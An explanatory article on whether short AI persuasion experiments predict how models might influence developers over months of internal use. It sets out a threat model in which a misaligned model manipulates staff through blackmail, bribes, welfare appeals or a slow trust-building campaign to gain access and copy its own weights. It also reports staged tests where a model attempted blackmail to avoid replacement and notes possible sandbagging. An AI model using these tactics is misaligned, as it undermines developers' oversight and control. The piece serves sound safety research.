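# Short persuasion tests and months-long working relationships between AI models and their developers

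## What is the dispute about short persuasion tests?

Research on AI persuasion studies how far conversation with an AI model changes what people believe or do. Most of the evidence comes from short-session tests, in which a researcher recruits people online, has each person talk to a model once, usually for several minutes, and then measures their views. Many of these tests concern politics. More recently, people who work on AI safety have asked whether the results also apply to developers, meaning the AI company staff who build, test, use or oversee the models, who are a quite different group from the people tested.

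In a short persuasion test, someone who fills in surveys for small fees might argue with a chatbot for ten minutes about a tax policy. She marks her agreement with the policy on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the argument, then closes the window. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the studies in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* much like this. Their UK participants could collect a fixed fee after two exchanges, and stayed for nine minutes on average.

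An engineer at the company that made the chatbot might have worked with the underlying model every day for six months. It drafts his code and catches his mistakes, and he can change which servers it can reach and which of its actions need human approval.

The dispute is about whether short persuasion tests support two inferences about longer working relationships. If the model moved the participant, and several thousand people like her, by ten points, one might infer that it could also talk the engineer into loosening its permissions. If it moved them by almost nothing, one might infer that the engineer has nothing to fear from it. The second inference matters more, because a company could offer it as a reason for giving the model more access.

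### Why a model might work on the people around it

AI companies usually use new models internally before releasing them to the public, a practice called internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Internal use continues after release, often with wider access or fewer safety filters than customers get. The models and the employees who use them can often reach training infrastructure, safety evaluations, security controls and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere.

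*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a risk analysis by Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, gives the fullest account of what could go wrong between a model and the staff. They consider a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users, but do not argue that any present model is like this. They argue that if a company deployed such a model internally, it would probably try to manipulate employees, would probably succeed unless the company had specific defences, and could do severe harm if it succeeded.

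The argument for the first step is that almost any goal is easier to pursue without restrictions, and that people are an obvious way around them. Computer security research has repeatedly found that people are the weakest link, and staff of every rank at an AI company talk to the model. Dassanayake and colleagues also point to tests in which models have strategically deceived people. In one, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. Because those scenarios were staged, they are better evidence that a model can think of blackmail than that it would blackmail someone in real use.

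For the second step, they rely partly on models' persuasive skill and partly on the situation. A model does not tire, can pick up personal information during routine work, and can appeal to the competitive pressure on AI companies. It may also know more than the employee about the technical matter, which makes a lie harder to catch. They conceded in July 2025 that the models of the day probably could not sustain a manipulation campaign in the real world. That concession is now dated. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that, by June 2026, models were more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation.

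They imagine several kinds of attack. A model might learn something compromising about an employee, perhaps by building trust over many conversations, and use it for blackmail. It might offer a bribe, which could work even if it tempted only a small fraction of ambitious staff. Or it might convince an employee that its welfare matters and that its restrictions wrong it, in which case the employee would be acting in good faith.

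Persuasion can also happen more slowly. For example, a model assigned to safety research might begin by making useful suggestions that turn out well. It then requests broader access to speed up safety work, and points to its record when a researcher hesitates. Over time it gathers a loose group of colleagues who speak up for it, and one of them eventually gives it access to its own weights, supposedly for an evaluation. This kind of persuasion is hard to spot because each message looks like ordinary help.

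The third step is that a model escapes oversight if it copies its weights to an outside server, and faces weaker checks on whatever it does next if it wears down a company's caution.

The overall risk can be treated as the product of four probabilities: that the model is misaligned, that it then tries to manipulate staff, that the attempt works, and that serious harm results. Persuasion tests mainly help estimate the third, so even a perfect test would leave the others uncertain. But a test that could show the third is close to zero would be very valuable, because the overall risk would then be low whatever the other three were.

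### Where the tests enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses extending them to advanced AI. The standard definition ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case for a public chatbot does not cover the same model when it is used in its developer's research department.

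A safety case may include an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) compares this to arguing that a robber won't steal a diamond because he is an infant, whereas other arguments might be that he is honest or in jail. To support an inability argument, testers give the model proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the harmful task either. Ten minutes with the survey participant would be a proxy task for six months with the engineer, and the dispute is about whether it is a good one.

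A safety case should address manipulation separately, because it is easy to leave out. Suppose the top claim is that the model will not copy its weights out of the company, with a tolerance of, say, one chance in a million per year. An engineer would instinctively support that claim by showing that the model cannot break into the servers. Dassanayake and colleagues would add a separate claim that the model cannot gain access through a person who is already authorized to enter. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a comparison of an example safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, with guidance on human insiders from the National Protective Security Authority. The reviewers were surprised that the case did not consider whether the AI could have a malign influence over employees.

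California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give companies a reason to close the gap. As Delaney and colleagues explain, both laws require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Their own reporting scheme separates misbehaviour by the AI from threats by human insiders. A case in which a model manipulates an engineer fits partly into both categories, because the engineer uses his access to further the model's goal.

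### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of validity

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a bias. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses this distinction. Some other writers reserve "persuasion" for giving honest reasons. Dassanayake and colleagues define manipulation more broadly, so that bribes, threats and even respectable-looking arguments can count as manipulation attacks.

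The difference between manipulation and persuasion in general matters less for the engineer than it seems to. If he widens the model's permissions because it gave him a good argument, it hasn't manipulated him in the narrow sense, but the permissions are as wide as if it had. An inability argument therefore has to cover persuasion in general, which short tests are better suited to measuring than manipulation alone. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it records whether people changed their minds or acted, and fair arguments may have contributed to that as well as manipulative ones.

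Whether a result carries over to the engineer is a question of external validity. In *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, Athey and Imbens (2016) quote the usual definition of this as how far a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. All four differ between the participant and the engineer. The participant is a member of the public who reads one argument on a set topic on a survey page, and the researcher records her mark on a scale. The engineer is a specialist at work who has thousands of exchanges, nearly all of them about something else, and the outcome of interest is an action. The timescale differs too, and an effect measured after ten minutes may be gone, or may have grown, months later. Predictions have already failed across much smaller differences. Akbulut and colleagues found that results for one subject area or country did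 not reliably carry over to another.

Ecological validity is a narrower idea: how closely a study's setting and task resemble the real situation it is meant to inform. A lifelike study's findings may hold only in the setting it resembles, while an artificial experiment may uncover something that holds everywhere. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) complain that psychologists use the term indiscriminately to attack laboratory work and seldom say what they mean by it. They advise researchers to name the particular context they care about instead of appealing to "the real world". That advice is useful here because a study that followed voters at home for two months would be far more lifelike than a ten-minute survey, but the voters' situation would still be nothing like that of an engineer deciding whether to approve a request from a model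 he knows well.

### Three differences that people run together

People who object that a short test is "not realistic" usually mean that it lacks at least one of three things. The first is length of exposure, since an engineer works with the model every day while a test participant meets it only once. The second is the relationship, meaning the trust, shared memory and dependence that can develop between a person and a model. The third is insider stakes, which are what a developer can give away or lose: access, secrets, a job, a reputation, or the safety of other people.

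Frequent contact, emotional attachment and broad permissions often occur together, but they need not. Someone can consult a model daily for a year without the model remembering earlier sessions and without feeling attached to it. A new employee may have powerful permissions on the first day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) independently varied how strongly a model sought a relationship and how often people talked to it. There is some evidence that contact alone accounts for much of the closeness people feel to an AI, since in *Tailored to you* (2026) this closeness depended more on sustained exposure than on personalisation.

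It is not obvious whether any of the three makes persuasion stronger or weaker. More time gives a model more attempts and lets it proceed by steps too small to notice, but it also gives the engineer more chances to catch it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of a single shopping session, mentions that repeated use could build trust and strengthen the effect, or might make people sceptical.

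A long relationship with a model could make a person easier or harder to persuade. Someone who has come to rely on a model may stop checking its work and may find it hard to refuse. But six months is long enough to learn where the model goes wrong, which a survey participant has no way of knowing. Some tactics may not need a relationship at all. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which discusses apps that try to stop their users from leaving, suggests that a message that arouses curiosity might work as well on a new user as on a long-term one. If so, a short test would already capture most of the effect of such tactics.

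Intuitions diverge most on whether higher stakes make people harder to manipulate. An engineer with a career to lose may think harder than someone asked for an opinion about a tax, and a request to switch off a safeguard is more suspicious. But high stakes also give a manipulator more to work with, since blackmail requires a secret and a bribe is only worthwhile if the person has access. The engineer may also do harm unknowingly, and if he thinks he is approving a routine request, he won't weigh the risk to his career. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) adopts the US government's definition of insider risk, under which an insider may misuse authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly".

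### Three positions

The first position is that short tests understate the risk to developers. On this view, the test removes most of what a capable manipulator would use. The model has no record of good work, no knowledge of the person beyond what it learns in a few minutes, nobody who depends on it, and nothing to offer or threaten. The slow campaign that Dassanayake and colleagues describe could not begin in ten minutes. A weak result would then show only that the model is bad at persuading people under conditions that no sensible attacker would choose.

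Others hold that short tests overstate how much AI models influence people in practice. The best-known versions of this view are about the public. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate" the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the best evidence comes from people whom researchers pay to talk to a chatbot, while outside the laboratory the main difficulty is getting people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasion seen in studies has not appeared in the world. The argument needs somewhat different premises for developers, since an engineer gives the model his attention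 all day. It would be roughly that a test participant has agreed to hear one side of a question on which she has little to lose, whereas the engineer is trying to get something else done, knows how models fail, can ask a colleague, and is responsible for the result.

The third position concerns what a test can show, and is compatible with either of the others. Clymer and colleagues observe that it is easy to show that a model has a dangerous ability by having it perform proxy tasks. Showing that it lacks the ability is harder, because it can fail for other reasons. The testers may have prompted the model badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. In a persuasion test, the testers may also have chosen the wrong people or given the model too little time. On this view, swaying strangers in ten minutes shows that a model can persuade, but failing to sway them gives little evidence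 about whether it could persuade the engineer.

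## What do the short experiments measure, and what have they found?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 provide much of the best evidence on how far a short conversation with an AI model can persuade people. They share a basic design.

### One experiment from start to finish

The participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* are UK adults, fluent in English, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online research. They pass a short writing test, read a consent form which mentions that they may talk to an AI model, and give a few facts about themselves. The software picks a political issue at random for each participant. Participants rate their agreement with three statements about their issue from 0 to 100 and write down why they hold that view.

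She is also randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, she talks for up to ten exchanges with a model instructed to persuade her of a particular stance, using one of eight strategies that range from telling stories to citing evidence. In the control group, no model tries to persuade her. Either way, she then rates the same statements again, explains any change of mind, and reads a debriefing.

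The result of the experiment is a subtraction:

effect = average opinion afterwards in the treatment group − average opinion afterwards in the control group

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, the treatment group ends at 61 and the control group ends at 51. The effect is 10 percentage points. The treatment group rose by 11, but it would probably have risen by one point anyway, as the control group did, perhaps because people thought about the issue a second time. The researchers also adjust for each person's starting opinion, which makes the estimate more precise.

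A "point" here is one step on the agreement scale. An effect of ten points could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, and it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. The difference is important for a safety case because a model that needs the help of a single engineer would gain a great deal from moving one engineer by eighty points, but nothing from moving a thousand by a few points each.

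### Four versions of the design

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the design during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Voters talked for about six minutes with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The paper's peer review file also describes an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

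*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* added human persuaders for comparison. Participants chatted by text without knowing whether their partner was a person or a model. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, so that they too had spent time in a conversation.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health. To hide the model's purpose in the finance version, they told participants that they were trying out an AI investment platform. Each participant divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with a model secretly instructed to favour one fund, and then divided the money again. The researchers then offered a £1 bonus, which the participant could keep or stake on the chosen strategy. In the health version, people chose between two food supplements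 and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. In the policy version, they could sign a petition and donate some or all of a £3 bonus to a civic group. The funds, supplements and civic groups were invented, and the researchers said so afterwards.

| Study | Participants | What they knew | Length of conversation | What they could lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 76,977 UK adults | They might talk to an AI | 9 minutes on average | Their time | Agreement with a political stance |
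| Lin and colleagues | Voters in the US, Canada and Poland | The AI would try to persuade them | About 6 minutes | Their time | Candidate preference and voting intention |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 6,923 people from Prolific | Not whether the partner was human | Median of 14 minutes, or 10 for donations | Up to £1 in the donation experiment | Agreement with a policy, or money given |
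| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 people in the UK, US and India | Not that the model had a hidden goal | At least five exchanges | A bonus of £3 or less | Change of belief, promises and payments |

The Google DeepMind study's results are hard to compare with the others because people in its comparison group turned over cards that argued for one side. The experiment therefore measured how much more a conversation influenced people than one-sided reading did. An effect of zero would mean that the model was no more influential than the cards, which might still have influenced people a good deal.

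### How far opinions move

*Levers* tested models from the leading companies, and most of them moved people by around ten points. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, and xAI's Grok-3 by about 9. People who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved by 6.9 points, 3.6 less than those who talked with it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that using ten times as much computation in a model's initial training was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. The difference was more than twice as large, at 3.5 points, between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training, which shapes how a model behaves in conversation.

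The team also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as an older version of GPT-4o. When the researchers combined the most effective model, instructions and training, the average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

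A test that simply tells an unmodified model to be persuasive may therefore considerably underestimate how persuasive the model could be.

Personal information helped less than public alarm about targeted messages would suggest. Models that knew a participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it and sometimes nine further facts about them were only 0.4 points more persuasive than models that knew nothing about them. But nine facts from a questionnaire reveal little about a person, and the result doesn't show how persuasive a model could be after working with someone for six months.

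The election experiments, like the policy experiments, found that conversations with AI can change people's views. The abstract of *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports larger effects on candidate preference than researchers usually find for video advertisements, even though people tend to have firmer views about presidential candidates than about policies such as a planning rule. According to Nature Asia (2025), a regional site of the journal that published the study, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This knowledge did not prevent the six-minute conversations from shifting their preferences.

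The experiments with human rivals give the best sense of how large ten points is. The organisers recruited 132 ordinary members of the public as persuaders, and ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 others to find the most persuasive. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

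The ordinary persuaders moved people by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's best performers by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI models averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments, and none of the 275 people in those experiments had an estimated effect above that average. The organisers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters improved to 9.7 points, though the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

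*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also reports how many participants changed sides, which the average effect doesn't show. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the groups that talked to humans.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more, so its advantage did not depend on ignorance. These figures don't show that experts resist AI persuasion, because they compare AI with human persuaders and the better-informed participants were still members of the public.

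### Why information matters so much

*Levers* compared eight persuasion strategies, including some from psychology, such as presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values or drawing out her views at length before arguing. These two did worse than the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, producing 10.6 points against 8.3 for the bare instruction.

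The researchers then counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Strategies that led models to make more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that the companies themselves had trained for conversation. Akbulut and colleagues interpret the election experiments similarly, concluding that the models persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence.

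*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* came closer to testing the explanation directly. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The researchers therefore slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

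This is good evidence that volume matters, although the restriction changed speed, length and content all at once. The researchers don't know why volume works. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They would then be relying on a shortcut, which makes fair persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation.

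In *Levers*, GPT-4o became more persuasive when told to concentrate on information, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive, because a model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to listeners' sense that their partner had lied. Nature Asia quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who commented on the election study and warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

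The finding about information density is relevant to concerns about developers, because technical work is full of claims that one person makes and another has no time to check. But it may apply less well to developers than to the people tested. It concerns opinions about public policy, where a typical participant has heard few of the arguments before, while an engineer who has spent years thinking about access controls has probably heard most of the arguments about them.

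### From opinions to actions

Experiments that record actions deserve extra weight because the worry about an engineer is what he might do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with a model could lead people to sign petitions and give money. It also found that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour could be unrelated, and that the information-heavy conversations that changed opinions most were less effective at getting people to act. Studies that measure only attitudes may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do.

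For the donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers therefore changed the model's instructions, asking it to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. They compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Both the model and the canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to that charity. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The model persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its lead came from larger gifts.

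The choice involved real money, which makes it harder to dismiss the opinion results as people ticking boxes to please the researcher. But the money was a windfall of a pound, and hardly anybody objects to the cause. The researchers describe the behaviour as low-stakes and note that AI may be more or less persuasive when more depends on the outcome.

Akbulut and colleagues found more mixed results. In finance, the model was more effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them, and getting people to stake their bonus. In public policy, it changed beliefs and increased the number of people willing to sign a petition, but donations did not differ significantly. In health, it had no significant effect on either kind of action. When the model was given a goal but not told to use manipulative tactics, people in the health experiments were less likely to strengthen their belief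 than people who had read the cards.

Some of this may be due to the experiment's design. The health cards were written as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to do better. Participants also found the model duller and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its script. Whatever the reason, a company that tested only health advice would have concluded that the model was barely persuasive, and one that tested only investment advice would have concluded the opposite.

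Every outcome in every subject area also differed between at least two of the three countries. Of the 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. On health and public policy, participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often than the others, yet they were more willing to commit themselves and to pay. Even within one experiment, then, people who are less likely to agree with a model can be more willing to do what it asks. A test of opinions alone would have ranked these groups in the wrong order on willingness to act.

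### Do manipulative tactics work better?

Only the Google DeepMind study set out to measure manipulation separately from persuasion in general. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics to pursue its hidden goal. In another, they gave it the goal without mentioning the tactics and told it not to deceive. A second AI model then read the policy conversations and marked eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

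Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not, so the model sometimes manipulated without being asked. But on most outcomes, the heavily manipulative version was no more successful than the other. The exceptions were in finance, where it strengthened more beliefs, and in health, where it reversed more of them.

Results for individual tactics were also inconsistent. In policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. None of the tactics was significantly associated with actions. These are correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way. A model might appeal to guilt when the person has already refused twice, in which case guilt would be correlated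 with failure without causing it.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates and how often it succeeds need separate measurements. A company therefore can't base its safety case only on a count of suspicious phrases in a model's output, though counting is cheaper than running experiments with thousands of people. A low count would not establish that the model was unpersuasive, because a model may persuade people effectively without manipulative tactics, as the results on information suggest.

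The researchers did not let participants leave the browser window during the policy experiments, because a quick search would have revealed that the civic groups were fictitious. This restriction probably favoured the model, since participants could not look things up as an engineer can.

### What remains after the conversation

Three of the four studies followed up with participants later. One month after people talked to GPT-4o, *Levers* found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third of the effect in the election experiments remained after more than a month.

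*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back, and 2,782 people from the experiments on opinions answered the same questions again, most of them about ten months after the conversation and some about five. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

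In the donation experiment, the conversation with the AI had no detectable lasting effect. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice, and those who had talked to the AI donated no more than the others.

The retention figures come from different models and different groups of people, so they do not form a single curve. The researchers also did not plan the ten-month follow-up in advance. The last figure is imprecise, and the true share of the original effect that remained could be as low as a thirtieth or as high as a quarter. Even so, most of the effect of one conversation seems to fade within months.

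Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. If a single conversation with a persuasive model has an effect of two points after ten months, short tests overstate lasting influence. But participants in these experiments had no further contact with the model, and the researchers say they do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla took up that question in their eight-week experiment. An engineer's change of opinion also doesn't have to last to matter. If he grants a permission on the day the model convinces him, it makes little difference that he would have changed his mind months later.

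The follow-up also helps address an old doubt about survey experiments, that participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer to match. The researchers argue that such guessing can't easily explain an effect still present months later. This is a fair argument for the part of the effect that lasted, but the eleven points that wore off may have been sincere changes of mind or partly politeness, and the follow-up can't distinguish between the two.

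### What these tests do well

The main strength of the short experiments is random assignment. Because chance decides who talks to the persuasive model, the two groups are alike on average in every respect, including ones nobody measured, so any later difference between them must be due to the conversation or to luck. It would be very hard to learn this by watching engineers at work. If the engineers who talked most to a model also gave it the most access, the model might have persuaded them to, or they might have been enthusiastic from the start.

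Large samples make results less subject to chance. With tens of thousands of participants, *Levers* established that personalisation adds between 0.2 and 0.6 points, an effect that a study of a few hundred people would have missed. No AI company employs enough engineers to run an experiment that large on its own staff.

The third strength is that the tests allow comparisons between models. Since every model faces the same issues and the same kind of participant, the tests can show that one version of GPT-4o is more persuasive than another, or that a particular kind of training makes a model more persuasive. A company could use such a test to check whether its next model is more persuasive than its last, which would be useful even if the score were a poor guide to how much the model would persuade the company's own staff.

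The researchers are fairly cautious about how far their results generalize. Lin and colleagues make the strongest claim. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, quotes them as saying that their results "unambiguously demonstrate" an effect on voters' attitudes and intentions across three countries with different electoral systems. Those voters were taking part in experiments, and Nature Asia adds that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real political life. Akbulut and colleagues accept that an online study can't fully reproduce real settings, and recommend testing a model in the places and subject areas where people will use it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers note that their participants had volunteered for the conversations and that persuader and listener were always strangers. They add that messages between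 people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that the AI's lead over strangers might not extend to persuaders whom the listener trusts.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is the most useful guide to which results might hold for a different audience. Its sample was not representative of the UK, but the researchers cite earlier work in which effects among paid online participants correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. They infer that the relative sizes of effects probably carry over even if the absolute sizes do not, so the more persuasive of two models in the test would probably also be more persuasive elsewhere. The earlier work compared only samples of the general public, however, and none of the four studies tested whether the same ranking would hold among people who build the models for a living.

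## What changes when a developer works with a model for months?

In late 2026, an engineer at a leading AI company usually supervises several agents rather than chatting with one assistant. Agents are models with tools for running code, searching files and sending messages, and he spends much of his day assigning them work and judging the results. He has far more contact with the model than a participant in a persuasion test does, but very little of it resembles an argument.

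### A day's work with the agents

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Infobae reported in October that an Anthropic securities filing put the share above 90% for September. In April 2026, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI generated 75% of the company's new code and described engineers as supervisors of teams of agents, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

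Models have taken on research more slowly than coding. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents could finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI research has not sped up significantly from end to end, and that humans are still involved in the parts that agents are automating.

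By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to a Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That makes the engineer's position more like a manager's than a friend's. The best figures on how people and models divide decisions come from customers. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from Anthropic, analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of execution decisions (how to do it). Each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output.

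Nobody reads all of that, and Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any moment. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action before it happens, and a second system selects roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a human.

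Staff also work with a model for weeks or months before its public release. Thousands of Google employees were already using Gemini 4 Argon when the company announced it, while most customers had to wait, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google planned to give its internal teams and selected security specialists a version without the usual restrictions on hacking. Employees may therefore use a model with the fewest safeguards when people know least about its faults.

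Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or about 520 hours over six months. That is some 3,500 times as long as the average conversation in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which lasted nine minutes. The ratio exaggerates the difference, since for much of that time the agent is working while the person does something else. Still, several things can happen over six months of use that can't happen in nine minutes.

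### What a good record is evidence for

The most obvious change is that the developer comes to trust the model because its work is good. A standard account of trust at work helps clarify what the developer can justifiably conclude from that work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They trace it to three beliefs about the other party: that it has ability (skill in the relevant area), benevolence (a wish to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any selfish motive) and integrity (adherence to principles that this person accepts).

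Good coding work is evidence of ability, but in this model of trust, ability is specific to an area. Excellent code is much weaker evidence that an agent's advice on access policy is sound. Coding work can also give some evidence of integrity, for example when the agent reports a failed test or a shortcut it took and the engineer can confirm the report. It gives hardly any evidence of benevolence, because an agent seeking the engineer's trust for its own purposes would also have reason to do good work.

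In the slow campaign that Dassanayake and colleagues describe, the model cites its record to a hesitant researcher so that she will treat its competence as proof of good motives.

How much a clean record should reassure a developer depends on what kind of misaligned model she is worried about. If a careless model would do something visibly wrong in one task out of 200, the chance that it would complete 1,000 tasks without a slip is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%, so a clean record of that length nearly rules it out. But a patient model that behaves perfectly until the right occasion would produce the same record every time, so the thousandth good result is no more evidence against it than the first. The patient model is also the kind that a safety case about manipulation most needs to exclude.

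Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also propose that judgements of integrity matter most early in a relationship, before people have much evidence about benevolence, and that perceived benevolence matters more as the relationship develops. If the same is true of people and AI models, a short test mostly leaves out perceived benevolence. Of the three beliefs, this one has the least support in the model's work and may do the most to make an engineer less cautious. Experiments on memory and attachment are relevant to whether people do come to credit a model with goodwill over several weeks.

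A long record also contains failures. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes. A researcher who has seen many such failures has good reason to doubt a confident answer.

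Anyone who takes the slow campaign seriously would doubt, for two reasons, that this protects the developer as much as it seems to.

The failures become rarer as models improve. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier, so new employees see fewer failures that would teach them to distrust the model than colleagues who started a year before. These failures also teach engineers only about the model's skill. An engineer who knows exactly where a model writes bad code may not know what it looks like when the model is trying to influence him.

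### Approvals, interruptions and habit

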